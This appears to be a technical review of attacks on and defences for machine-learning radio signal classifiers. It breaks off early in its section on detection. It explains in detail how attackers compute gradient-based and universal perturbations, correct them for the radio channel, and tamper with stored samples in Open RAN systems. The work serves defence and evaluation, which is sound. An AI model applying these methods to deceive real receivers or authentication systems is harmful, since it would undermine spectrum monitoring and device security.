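# Defending Machine-Learning Radio Signal Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations: Detection, Removal and Reduced Sensitivity

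## How signal classifiers work and how small perturbations fool them

A radio signal classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a short stretch of received radio signal to a class. The class may be a particular transmitting device, but in most of the research it is the modulation scheme, the rule by which a transmitter turns data into changes of a radio wave. Neural networks have been the usual models for this task since about 2016. In 2018 researchers showed that these networks share a weakness with image classifiers. An attacker can make the network output the wrong class by adding a weak, specially computed signal, called an adversarial perturbation, that leaves the original signal almost unchanged. Defending a classifier means keeping its output correct under such an attack, or at least detecting when the output is unreliable.

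### What a classifier receives and returns

A transmitter sends data by changing the amplitude, phase or frequency of a wave. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches between two phases, so each symbol, the shortest unit of transmission, carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases to carry two bits per symbol, and 16QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to carry four. Analogue schemes such as AM and FM vary the wave continuously with a voice signal. A receiver must know the scheme to recover the data. Usually a protocol specifies it, but modulation classification means identifying the scheme without help from the transmitter.

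Several kinds of user need to identify the signals they receive. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) lists regulators who police the spectrum and radios that look for free frequencies and must recognise who already occupies them. Network operators can trace interference by its modulation, which *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as especially useful in ground-to-air communication for civil aviation. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) adds receivers on links where the transmitter changes its modulation as conditions change. A receiver that can identify the modulation does not have to be told of each change. The same paper describes military listeners, who must know an adversary's modulation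 before trying to decode the traffic.

The classifier usually takes a series of I/Q samples as input. To produce them, the receiver multiplies the incoming wave by a cosine and by a sine at the carrier frequency, filters out the fast-varying parts of the results and digitises the rest. Each sample consists of two real numbers, the in-phase value $I[n]$ and the quadrature value $Q[n]$, written as one complex number, $y[n] = I[n] + jQ[n]$. The magnitude of $y[n]$ is the wave's amplitude, and its angle is the wave's phase. The samples of an undistorted BPSK signal therefore fall on two opposite points in the complex plane, and those of a QPSK signal fall on four. The network receives a window of $N$ samples as a table with two rows and $N$ columns, so a 128-sample window contains 256 numbers.

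That is a short look at a signal. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, put such a window at about 128 microseconds, assuming a million samples a second, and at 8 to 16 symbols. The window also holds much that the transmitter never sent. Mismatched oscillators rotate the points of the plane, mismatched clocks stretch the signal in time, reflections from buildings add delayed copies, and the receiver's own electronics add thermal noise. Huang and colleagues write the received window as

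$$\mathbf{r} = \mathcal{G}(Q_k, \boldsymbol{\eta}) + \mathbf{n},$$

where $Q_k$ is one of $K$ candidate modulations, $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ collects the unknown offsets and channel effects, and $\mathbf{n}$ is noise. The classifier has to recover $k$ whatever the values of the other two.

How hard that is depends mostly on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers usually give it in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the noise has a hundred times the power of the signal.

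The network's last layer returns a probability for each class, and the classifier picks the most probable one. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. For a single window $x$ with true label $y$, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. The 2016 network of O'Shea and colleagues had two convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the window, and two fully connected layers. At low SNR, it performed as well as classifiers built on hand-designed statistics with 2.5 to 5 dB less SNR. A version of it named VT-CNN2 became the standard target for attacks.

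Newer networks are more accurate, but the signals themselves still limit them. *HFEMCNet* (Ijaz and Aafaq, 2026) reports accuracy on an eleven-class benchmark of about 9% at an SNR of −20 dB, no better than guessing, rising to 90% at 0 dB and 93% at 10 dB. Its average over the benchmark's twenty noise levels is about 63%, so an accuracy figure means little without its SNR. Some errors persist even in strong signals, and O'Shea and colleagues explained two of them in 2016. The four points of QPSK are a subset of the eight points of 8PSK, so a short run of 8PSK symbols can be indistinguishable from QPSK. During pauses in speech, wideband FM and one form of AM both reduce to a bare carrier tone. These errors occur without an attacker, so they should not be counted as failures of a defence.

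### The two datasets behind most results

Nearly every accuracy figure in this field comes from one of two public collections.

| | RML2016.10a | RML2018.01A |
|---|---|---|
| Modulations | 11 (8 digital, 3 analogue) | 24 (19 digital, 5 analogue) |
| Samples per window | 128 | 1,024 |
| SNR range | −20 to 18 dB, steps of 2 dB | −20 to 30 dB, steps of 2 dB |
| Windows | 220,000 | about 2.56 million |
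| Origin | simulation | simulation and laboratory recordings |

O'Shea and West made the first dataset with GNU Radio, a free toolkit for building radios in software. They used speech from an episode of the podcast *Serial* for the analogue modulations and the works of Shakespeare for the digital ones, scrambling the text so that all bit patterns were equally likely. They then used a channel simulator to add oscillator and clock drift, fading and noise, cut the result into windows and normalised each one. The dataset holds 1,000 windows for every combination of modulation and SNR.

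RML2018.01A comes from *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017). It adds dense schemes such as 256QAM, which are easy to confuse in a short, noisy window. Longer windows help. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) describes 128 samples as too few for extracting signal statistics, and treats RML2018.01A as a remedy for most such problems. But the longer window also gives an attacker 2,048 numbers to manipulate instead of 256, and results from one dataset need not carry over to the other.

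Both collections are largely synthetic. O'Shea and colleagues argued, fairly, in 2016 that real transmitters also generate their signals by a fixed recipe and that engineers have good models of what a channel does. The 2017 experiments show the limits of this argument. The team sent signals between two software radios standing almost side by side in a laboratory. A network trained on simulated signals scored 94% on simulated signals but 87% on the recordings, even though conditions were very gentle and no attacker was present.

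Researchers have nonetheless kept using the datasets. *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2022) found that most research used RML2016.10a, and *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) still describes both datasets as widely used. DeepSig, which distributes them, now offers its datasets for historical and educational use and advises engineers to build new ones from real data. A defence tested only on these two datasets has been shown to work only on simulated channels and, at most, in one quiet room.

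### What makes a perturbation adversarial

If the received window is a vector $x$ and the attacker adds a perturbation $r$, the classifier receives $x + r$. The perturbation succeeds if it changes the label, and the attacker wants $r$ to be as small as possible. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a QPSK signal that a classifier labels as 16QAM after the perturbation is added, and stresses that such perturbations are not just samples of white noise.

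Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation $r$. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$. Its square is the perturbation's energy, which makes it the natural quantity to limit in radio, where a stronger perturbation takes more transmit power. The L-infinity norm, $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$, is the largest change to any single entry. Its use here comes from image research, where it limits the change to any one pixel.

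A little geometry explains why a computed perturbation does so much more than noise. For small $r$ the loss changes by approximately

$$L(\theta, x + r, y) - L(\theta, x, y) \approx r^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss rises as each input number rises. If $r$ points along the gradient, all of its length counts. If $r$ is random, it spreads over all 256 directions of a 128-sample window, and typically only a sixteenth of its length (one over the square root of 256) lies along the gradient, with either sign. To push the loss equally far, random noise would need roughly 256 times the power, or 24 dB more. The approximation fails for large perturbations, so the figure is only a guide to the size of the advantage.

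The attacker obtains the gradient with the same machinery that trains the network. Training holds the signals fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss; an attack, as Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, put it, is the inverse, holding the parameters fixed and changing the signal to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

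$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Every entry moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Under an L-infinity limit that is the best possible single step if the loss is close to linear. The corresponding step under an L2 limit follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\varepsilon$, and usually goes by the name of fast gradient method (FGM):

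$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon \,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2}.$$

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label computes the loss for that label instead and steps in the direction that lowers it.

Networks are not linear, however, and the best direction changes as the signal moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient each time. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, write it as

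$$\tilde{x}_{n+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{x,\varepsilon}\!\left\{\tilde{x}_n + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, \tilde{x}_n, y)\right)\right\}.$$

The projection returns the signal to the nearest point within the allowed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. For an L-infinity limit, it clips each entry to the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$. For an L2 limit, it scales the whole perturbation down to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that. The basic iterative method (BIM), which appears in many comparisons, takes the same signed steps and clips after each one.

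Three other attacks recur in the literature. DeepFool approximates the boundaries between classes as flat surfaces, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks without hand-tuning and counts an input as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four.

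The limits of different attacks are not always comparable. FGSM moves all $2N$ numbers in a window by the same amount, so its energy is $2N\varepsilon^2$, and Flowers and colleagues used this to set its power exactly. An iterative attack such as BIM may move some numbers by less than its L-infinity limit, so the limit only caps the power. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a separate threshold for BIM and no power ratio. An L-infinity limit is also relative to the scale of the data, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ may be negligible or overwhelming depending on how the experimenter normalised the windows.

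### The first demonstration on radio signals

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, applied these methods to modulation classification, attacking the VT-CNN2 classifier on the RML2016.10a dataset. They also introduced two ratios that the field still uses to measure attacks. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by the noise power, and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the same power divided by the signal power. In decibels, the PNR equals the PSR plus the SNR.

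Their first attack assumes the attacker knows the network's parameters and the exact signal. For each class, the algorithm computes the gradient direction towards that class, then searches by repeated halving for the smallest step in that direction that changes the label. It keeps the shortest of these steps. With perturbations as strong as the noise, VT-CNN2 misclassified every signal at all three SNR levels the researchers tested. Accuracy fell considerably even with perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise.

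An attacker seldom knows a signal before it arrives, so Sadeghi and Larsson also built a universal perturbation, a single vector meant to work on many signals. They stacked the normalised gradients of a sample of windows in a matrix and took its first principal component, the direction the gradients have most in common. This took 0.3 seconds for 50 windows, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an older method from image research. At a PSR of −10 dB, the universal perturbation cut accuracy by half, and it reduced accuracy far more than Gaussian noise of the same power did.

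The perturbation worked almost as well when the researchers computed it on a substitute network with a different architecture, and it still worked when they shifted it in time by a random amount. An attacker would then need neither the victim's parameters nor precise timing. As Flowers and colleagues objected, however, the researchers added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input without applying channel effects to it, which assumes that the attacker controls what arrives at the receiver.

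The 2018 percentages were measured on VT-CNN2, which is now an old and rather weak network, but better architectures have the same problem. By 2025, attention-based networks called transformers had surpassed earlier models at this task. Small perturbations fool them too, so Zhang and colleagues designed their 2025 defence for transformers.

### How much power an attack needs

To compare attacks at a stated PNR, an experimenter has to turn the ratio into a limit on the vector $r$. The complication is that the windows in these datasets contain signal and noise already mixed. Let the signal power be $S$ and the noise power $N_0$. The two are independent, so the received power is their sum, and dividing by $N_0$ gives

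$$\frac{S + N_0}{N_0} = \mathrm{SNR} + 1.$$

The noise thus accounts for a share of $1/(\mathrm{SNR}+1)$ of the received energy $\|x\|_2^2$. The perturbation may have PNR times the energy of the noise, which yields the formula that Zhang and colleagues use in both their 2024 and their 2025 work:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{\mathrm{PNR}\cdot\|x\|_2^2}{\mathrm{SNR}+1}.$$

Both ratios enter the formula as plain numbers, not decibels. A common test point is an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, which convert to 10 and 1, so $\varepsilon^2 = \|x\|_2^2/11$. The received energy is ten parts signal and one part noise, and the attacker adds one more part. The perturbation therefore has a tenth of the signal's power, a PSR of −10 dB. Because length scales with the square root of energy, the perturbation is about 30% as long as $x$, which may seem large to readers who know image attacks.

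The perturbation defeats the classifier because of its direction. Random noise of the same strength would do little harm. It would double the noise power and lower the SNR from 10 dB to 7 dB, and Ijaz and Aafaq measured practically the same accuracy, about 93%, at 6 dB and 10 dB.

Sadeghi and Larsson proposed to regard a perturbation as imperceptible, or nearly so, if its PNR is at most 0 dB, and later authors have mostly followed them. The rule compares two powers, and its meaning changes a good deal with the SNR, as the formula shows when the PNR stays at 0 dB:

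| SNR | Perturbation energy relative to received energy | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 91% | 10 dB |
| 0 dB | 50% | 0 dB |
| 10 dB | 9.1% | −10 dB |
| 18 dB | 1.6% | −18 dB |

In a weak signal, an "imperceptible" perturbation can be ten times stronger than the signal itself. The rule also doesn't establish that the attack is undetectable. In the 10 dB case, a perturbation unrelated to the rest of the window raises the total received power by about 0.4 dB. A simple power meter would probably miss that increase among ordinary fluctuations, but a detector that examines the shape of the signal has more information to use.

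### Scoring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked signals that a protected classifier identifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked signals that it identifies correctly, and is meaningful only when reported with the attack, the power limit and the SNR. Robust accuracy is often lower against an attack that takes the defence into account than against one aimed at the classifier alone.

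Success is harder to measure when a defence can reject a signal instead of classifying it. In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues set a threshold at which the system rejected 10% of the clean signals that it would otherwise have classified correctly. They counted a rejection as an error if the signal was clean and as a success if it was attacked. This scoring suits a military listener, who loses little by discarding a doubtful signal, but not a receiver that needs the label to continue working. A system that rejected everything would score 100% under attack and 0% without one. The share of attacked signals that the classifier still labels correctly is best reported separately from the share that the system flags.

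A defence's score also depends on which test signals are attacked. Some experimenters attack only the windows that the classifier already gets right, and others attack all of them. At 10 dB on RML2016.10a, even a current network misclassifies about 7% of windows before any attack, and an older one misclassifies considerably more, so the two procedures can give noticeably different scores for the same defence.

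There are three kinds of defence. Detection methods check a signal for signs of manipulation and flag it if they find any, so that nobody acts on a false label. Removal methods try to filter out or subtract the perturbation, or reconstruct the original signal, before classification. Desensitising methods change the classifier, mostly through its training, so that a perturbation of limited power no longer changes the label.

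## Specifying the attacker

A defence may stop one attacker and fail against another who knows more or has better access to the signal, so the first task is to write down what the attacker can do. This description determines which attacks a test must include and how strong they should be. Sometimes it also shows that the remedy lies outside signal processing.

### Three situations

Researchers use much the same attack formulas in three situations that otherwise have little in common.

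A transmitter may perturb its own signal so that an eavesdropper cannot identify the modulation. The transmitter is then the attacker, and the classifier belongs to the eavesdropper. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, simulated this with eight digital modulations. The transmitter knows its signal perfectly, and the perturbation travels with the signal, so the two arrive aligned. It cannot know the noise in the eavesdropper's receiver, which partly masks the perturbation. Even so, at an SNR of 20 dB, a perturbation with about 7% of the signal's energy cut accuracy from 98.6% to 1.7% on 8PSK and from 99.6% to 7% on QPSK. Accuracy on CPFSK, a scheme that shifts the frequency smoothly, fell only from 100% to 96.3%. Average accuracy over all eight modulations fell from 87% to 33%.

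In the second situation, a third party transmits a perturbation while someone else's signal is on the air. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write the received window as

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{H}_t\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{H}_a\,\boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{n}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the transmitted signal, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the perturbation and $\mathbf{n}$ the noise. The diagonal matrices $\mathbf{H}_t$ and $\mathbf{H}_a$ describe how the paths from the transmitter and from the attacker scale and rotate each sample. The attacker chooses only $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Timing also limits the attacker, because the gradient depends on every sample in the window. An attacker who listens first and computes afterwards is too late for that window, unless the signal is predictable.

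In the third situation, the attacker alters samples after the receiver has recorded them, so no transmission is needed. Most of the work on it concerns Open RAN, a design for mobile networks in which components from different vendors exchange data over open interfaces and third-party apps help run the network. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), the radio side buffers I/Q samples, and a controller fetches the last 10 milliseconds. A service then converts these samples into a spectrogram, a picture of power over time and frequency, and stores it in a database that several apps can access. The app that looks for interference reads its input from this database. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), a malicious app altered the stored data with FGSM and PGD.

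Such an app needs write access. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) lists plausible ways to get it, including careless permissions and a compromised supplier. Modulation classifiers have the same exposure. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) assumes an attack on samples moving between Open RAN components or stored at the network's edge.

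| | Transmitter hiding its modulation | Third party over the air | Tampering with stored samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal? | Yes, but not the receiver's noise | Seldom in advance | Yes, noise included |
| Synchronised with it? | Yes | Roughly, at best | Exactly |
| Controls the channel? | No, but signal and perturbation share it | No, and has a separate path to the receiver | No channel in between |
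| Main limit | Its own receiver must still decode | Power and the risk of discovery | Access rights and computing time |

Most experiments add the perturbation directly to the classifier's input, which reproduces the third situation exactly and the other two only approximately. Ordinary computer security also helps most in the third situation. A digital signature made when the samples are recorded would expose any later change, however small, but no such check exists for a radio wave.

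### What the attacker knows about the classifier and its defence

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither, and usually computes the perturbation on a substitute network, hoping it will also fool the real one. Many real attackers would fall in between. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) measured the intermediate cases on a network that distinguishes Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals in windows of 512 samples. The network was about 91% accurate without an attack.

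| What the attacker knows about the network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| Architecture and settings, but not the weights | 19.7% | 38.4% |
| Types and order of layers, but not their sizes | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| General type of network only | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| Nothing (the substitute is of another type) | 48.4% | 77.0% |

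DeepFool is the stronger attack with full knowledge and the weaker one in every other row. It stops as soon as the substitute network's label changes, which leaves the signal just across a boundary that may lie elsewhere in the real network. FGSM always uses the full power allowed, here 12.1 dB below the signal, and so overshoots the boundary. DeepFool's power varied from row to row and was 20 dB below the signal in the last, so that comparison overstates the classifier's robustness. A defender who tests only with minimal perturbations from a substitute network will probably overestimate how robust the classifier is.

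Hiding the weights from a black-box attacker does little good if the attacker can see the labels the classifier returns. In the Open RAN attack of Gajjar and colleagues, the malicious app observes the victim classifier's inputs and labels, trains several networks on these pairs, and keeps the one that agrees best with the victim.

An attacker may know the classifier without knowing the defence. Suppose a processing step $g$ stands in front of the classifier $f$. A classifier-only attack chooses the perturbation $\delta$ to maximise $L(f(x+\delta), y)$, as if $g$ were absent. A defence-aware attack maximises $L(f(g(x+\delta)), y)$. "White-box" often means only that the attacker knows $f$. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, for instance, describe their attacks as white-box, but when a reconstruction model cleans the signal first, the attack uses only the classifier's gradient.

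A filter that roughly halves the success rate of attacks designed against the classifier alone can do almost nothing against an attacker who expects it. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) simulated an eavesdropper who filters the signal to a band of 135 kHz before classifying it. The SNR was 18 dB, and the perturbation had a hundredth of the signal's power. Four existing attacks changed the label of 92% to 98% of correctly classified signals without the filter, but only 41% to 45% with it. The researchers then passed the gradient through the same filter at every step of the attack, and confined the perturbation to the parts of the window that most influenced the classifier. This version succeeded on 92.8% of signals before the filter and 90.2% after it. The attacker did not need the exact filter, as the success rate stayed between 88% and 90% across four filter designs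 and three bandwidths.

### Perturbations computed in advance

A universal perturbation is the usual answer to the attacker's timing problem. Besides the principal-component method of Sadeghi and Larsson, there is an older iterative one, which Gajjar and colleagues use. It begins with $u = 0$ and goes through a set of recorded signals. Whenever $x_i + u$ still gets the original label $C(x_i)$, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that changes it,

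$$r_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x_i + u + r) \neq C(x_i),$$

then replaces $u$ by $u + r_i$ and shrinks the result to the permitted size. It repeats this until $u$ fools the desired share of the signals. For a targeted version, the attacker requires one chosen label instead of any wrong one.

A universal perturbation is a single vector that works across inputs, so the attacker can compute it before the signal arrives. This helps even an attacker with access to stored data, because the faster Open RAN apps work in cycles of 10 milliseconds to a second, and computing a fresh perturbation for every input may take too long. However, the universal attack is weaker. With four substitute networks and a limit of 0.3 on the change to any input value, universal perturbations cut the interference classifier's accuracy to between 75% and 90%, compared with between 36% and 57%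 for perturbations computed for each input. A single fixed vector also gives the defender something to estimate and subtract, although an attacker can avoid this by training a generator that produces many different vectors.

### What the channel does to a perturbation

Kim and colleagues attacked the VT-CNN2 classifier on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. The channel between attacker and receiver had Rayleigh fading, a standard model of a path with many reflections. When they ignored this channel in designing the perturbation, accuracy at low PNR stayed close to its level without an attack. The fading scaled and rotated the transmitted samples, so the perturbation no longer pointed in the direction that fools the network.

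An attacker who knows the channel can correct for this. The obvious way is to divide each sample of the desired perturbation by the channel's gain, so that it arrives in the right shape. This did not work well, because it spends most of the power where the channel is weakest. The better way follows from the linear approximation of the loss. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient at the receiver, the loss rises in proportion to the overlap between $\mathbf{g}$ and the received perturbation $\mathbf{H}_a\boldsymbol{\delta}$. For a fixed transmit power, the overlap is largest when

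$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \propto \mathbf{H}_a^{*}\,\mathbf{g},$$

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. The conjugate undoes the rotation and puts more power where the channel is strong. Take two samples that the attacker would like to change equally, with channel gains of 1 and 0.1. Division puts 99% of the power into the second sample and raises the loss only about a fifth as far as the conjugate rule does. In the experiments, an attack without a fixed target label that used this rule did the most damage at most power levels.

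Knowledge of the channel mattered more than knowledge of the signal. A universal perturbation built from 40 earlier recordings and the exact channel did more damage than attacks that used the current signal but knew only the channel's statistical distribution. Using a substitute network in place of the victim's also weakened the attack. When the substitute had one more hidden layer than the victim, the universal attack performed about as poorly at high PNR as one that ignored the channel.

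A perturbation designed for one receiver also had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. The attacker could fool both with one transmission by correcting each receiver's gradient for its channel and adding the results, but this requires knowing both channels.

These results favour the defender, especially if the receiver never transmits, because the attacker then has no signal from which to measure the path. But they come from a simulation with strong fading. In the simulations of Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, where the channel added noise without fading, FGSM with no correction still reduced the accuracy of VT-CNN2 to about 40% at a PNR of 0 dB, with the signal 10 dB above the noise. An attacker close to the antenna with a clear view of it may also face a channel with little fading.

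### Misalignment and interruption

Kim and colleagues assumed that the perturbation arrives exactly synchronized with the signal, which is a hard condition to meet. O'Shea and colleagues assumed a rate of one million samples per second for this kind of data. At that rate, each sample lasts one microsecond, so a microsecond of processing or an extra 300 metres of travel shifts the perturbation by one sample.

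Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler measured how misalignment weakens an attack by shifting FGSM perturbations computed for individual windows. A shift of a single sample weakened the attack considerably. On RML2016.10a, the attack stopped weakening at a shift of around ten samples, about the length of one symbol in that dataset. Beyond that, a weak perturbation ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) did no more harm than random noise of equal power. On the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals, the attack kept weakening until the shift reached about 100 samples, and even badly shifted perturbations did more damage than noise.

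Sadeghi and Larsson found that random shifts hardly matter. This is compatible with the other result because they tested universal perturbations and shifted them circularly, so samples pushed out at one end of the window came back in at the other. An attacker who transmits a 128-sample universal perturbation repeatedly produces this effect automatically, because any 128 consecutive samples of the repeated signal are a circular shift of the original. A defender should therefore not count on misalignment to weaken an attack unless the perturbation depends on the individual signal.

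Interruptions in the perturbation protect the classifier less than misalignment does. An attacker might transmit only part of the time to avoid discovery, or start late after detecting the signal. With windows of 512 samples, losing up to 50 samples of the perturbation made little difference, and with 300 missing, the attack still did more damage than noise of equal power. On the shorter windows of RML2016.10a, once more than ten samples were missing, the attack weakened almost in proportion to the number missing.

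### Attacks on device fingerprinting

Some signal classifiers identify the transmitter itself from tiny manufacturing differences in its analogue parts. A network can use this "fingerprint" to authenticate cheap sensors, so a wrong label may admit an impostor. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on such classifiers using 20 LoRa devices (low-power radios for sensors) in two groups of ten. They recorded the devices in an office from two metres away.

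An attacker with full knowledge of a convolutional network used PGD to cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% at a PSR of −30 dB. Impersonating one chosen device took more power. The network assigned 71.6% of packets to that device at −25 dB and nearly 99% at −5 dB. A specification for an authentication system should therefore include which error the attacker wants, since the two goals require such different amounts of power.

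Universal perturbations transferred well between networks of related design. Those computed on one recurrent network, a type that processes the signal step by step, fooled other recurrent networks on 87% to 90% of packets. The rate between recurrent and convolutional networks ranged from 49% to 87%. The limit is about 90% because a strong universal perturbation makes the network assign every packet to the same device, and with ten devices that answer is right a tenth of the time. A perturbation computed from recordings made in late summer 2022 worked about as well on signals from the following January.

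In the hardest test, the attacker's devices and type of network differed from the victim's, and the perturbation began after the packet had started. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical symbols. The simulated attacker used the first two to synchronise and was then delayed by up to another millisecond, which left roughly two thirds of this opening to perturb. At a PSR of −18 dB, the perturbation still fooled the convolutional network on 81.7% of packets, while noise of the same power had almost no effect.

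Ma and colleagues call these settings practical, but they added the perturbation digitally to the processed spectrogram that the network takes as input, and never transmitted it. A real attacker's wave would mix with the signal before the receiver computes the spectrogram, and the attacker could not set individual spectrogram values from a distance. The power ratios also describe the processed input, so they do not measure how much power a transmitter would need. The study is good evidence that fingerprint classifiers are fragile and that perturbations carry over between devices and networks, but much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do by radio.

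### What "imperceptible" means for radio

An attack also needs a limit on its strength, which authors justify in different ways. Sadeghi and Larsson require the perturbation to be no stronger than the noise. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler consider a perturbation hidden if it is more than 10 dB weaker than the signal, because earlier work had detected interference at that level. The two limits are equal at an SNR of 10 dB. At 18 dB, the second allows 8 dB more power than the first, and at 0 dB it allows 10 dB less.

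Neither matters much to a transmitter that perturbs its own signal, which mainly needs to limit the bit-error rate, the share of data bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly. The perturbation of Hameed and colleagues had seven times the power of the noise at an SNR of 20 dB, far too much to be imperceptible by the noise rule. Yet the intended receiver, helped by an error-correcting code, decoded 8PSK without errors, while the eavesdropper recognised it less than 2% of the time. The same perturbation caused many more bit errors on 64QAM, whose points lie close together. The researchers reduced these errors by moving the signal only in directions that leave the bit-error rate roughly unchanged, but the rate remained well above that of unperturbed 64QAM.

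Wen and colleagues add that the PSR should be measured after filtering, so that it counts only the perturbation power inside the signal's band. This is sensible for comparing attacks on a receiver that filters. They also interpret a higher value as better concealment, but this is less convincing because the ratio mainly measures how much of the perturbation passes the filter.

The right limit on a perturbation depends on who might notice the attack. A third-party attacker has to stay below the thresholds that the receiver's operator monitors, but has no reason to avoid causing bit errors at the intended receiver unless a burst of them would raise an alarm. For stored samples, neither noise power nor bit errors set a natural limit, so the limit depends on whether anyone compares the data with the original or checks whether it looks plausible.

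### A specification for one receiver

The following example is for a regulator's monitoring station that identifies the modulation of unknown signals. The station only receives signals, and it processes its samples on site.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does the classifier do? | Assigns 128-sample windows to 11 modulations, at SNRs of 10 dB and above |
| Who attacks, and from where? | A third party, by radio, possibly within sight of the antenna |
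| What does the attacker want? | Any wrong label |
| Does the attacker know the signal? | Not in advance, but has recordings of similar signals |
| Does the attacker know the classifier? | Yes, including its weights |
| Does the attacker know the defence? | Yes, including its settings |
| Does the attacker know the channel? | Only its statistical distribution; run a second test with the exact channel |
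| Is the perturbation synchronised? | No; it repeats continuously, so test all 128 shifts |
| How strong may it be? | PNR up to 0 dB, measured at the receiver after its filter |
| What lies outside the specification? | Tampering with stored samples |

Some entries deliberately favour the attacker. The station's operator cannot be sure that the weights will stay secret, and an attacker without them can still use a substitute network effectively. An attacker is unlikely to know the exact channel to a receiver that never transmits, so a test that assumes this knowledge gives a lower bound on accuracy and should be reported next to the more realistic figure. The specification must also state where the PNR is measured, because studies differ. Sadeghi and Larsson measured it at the classifier's input, whereas Kim and colleagues limited the attacker's transmit power.

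If the station later starts uploading its samples to a shared database, the last row no longer holds. The operator then needs a second specification, in which the attacker knows each recorded window, aligns the perturbation with it exactly, and does not have to send the perturbation through a radio channel.

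## Detecting perturbed signals

A detector lets the receiver decline to name a signal's modulation. An attacker must then cause a wrong label without triggering the detector. Most detectors compute a number that tends to differ between clean and perturbed signals, and compare it with a threshold. The number may come from the waveform, the classifier's output probabilities, or the network's inner layers.

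### Statistical tests on batches of signals

Some of the earliest detectors for perturbed radio signals were simple statistical tests. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) presents two, designed for a jammer as the defender. The jammer listens for BPSK because many packets begin with a BPSK section, and a receiver loses the whole packet if interference corrupts that section. The transmitter perturbs its signal so that the jammer's classifier mistakes BPSK for something else, and the tests are meant to detect that perturbation.

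One test uses the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), which for a window of $N$ samples is

$$\mathrm{PAPR} = \frac{\max_n |y[n]|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |y[n]|^2}.$$

Each modulation has its own typical range of peak-to-average ratios. A greater distance or a different amplifier setting multiplies the peak and the average by the same factor, so the ratio is unaffected by changes in signal strength that would make a test of raw amplitude unreliable. Reflections can still change the ratio, because delayed copies overlap with the signal and alter its peaks.

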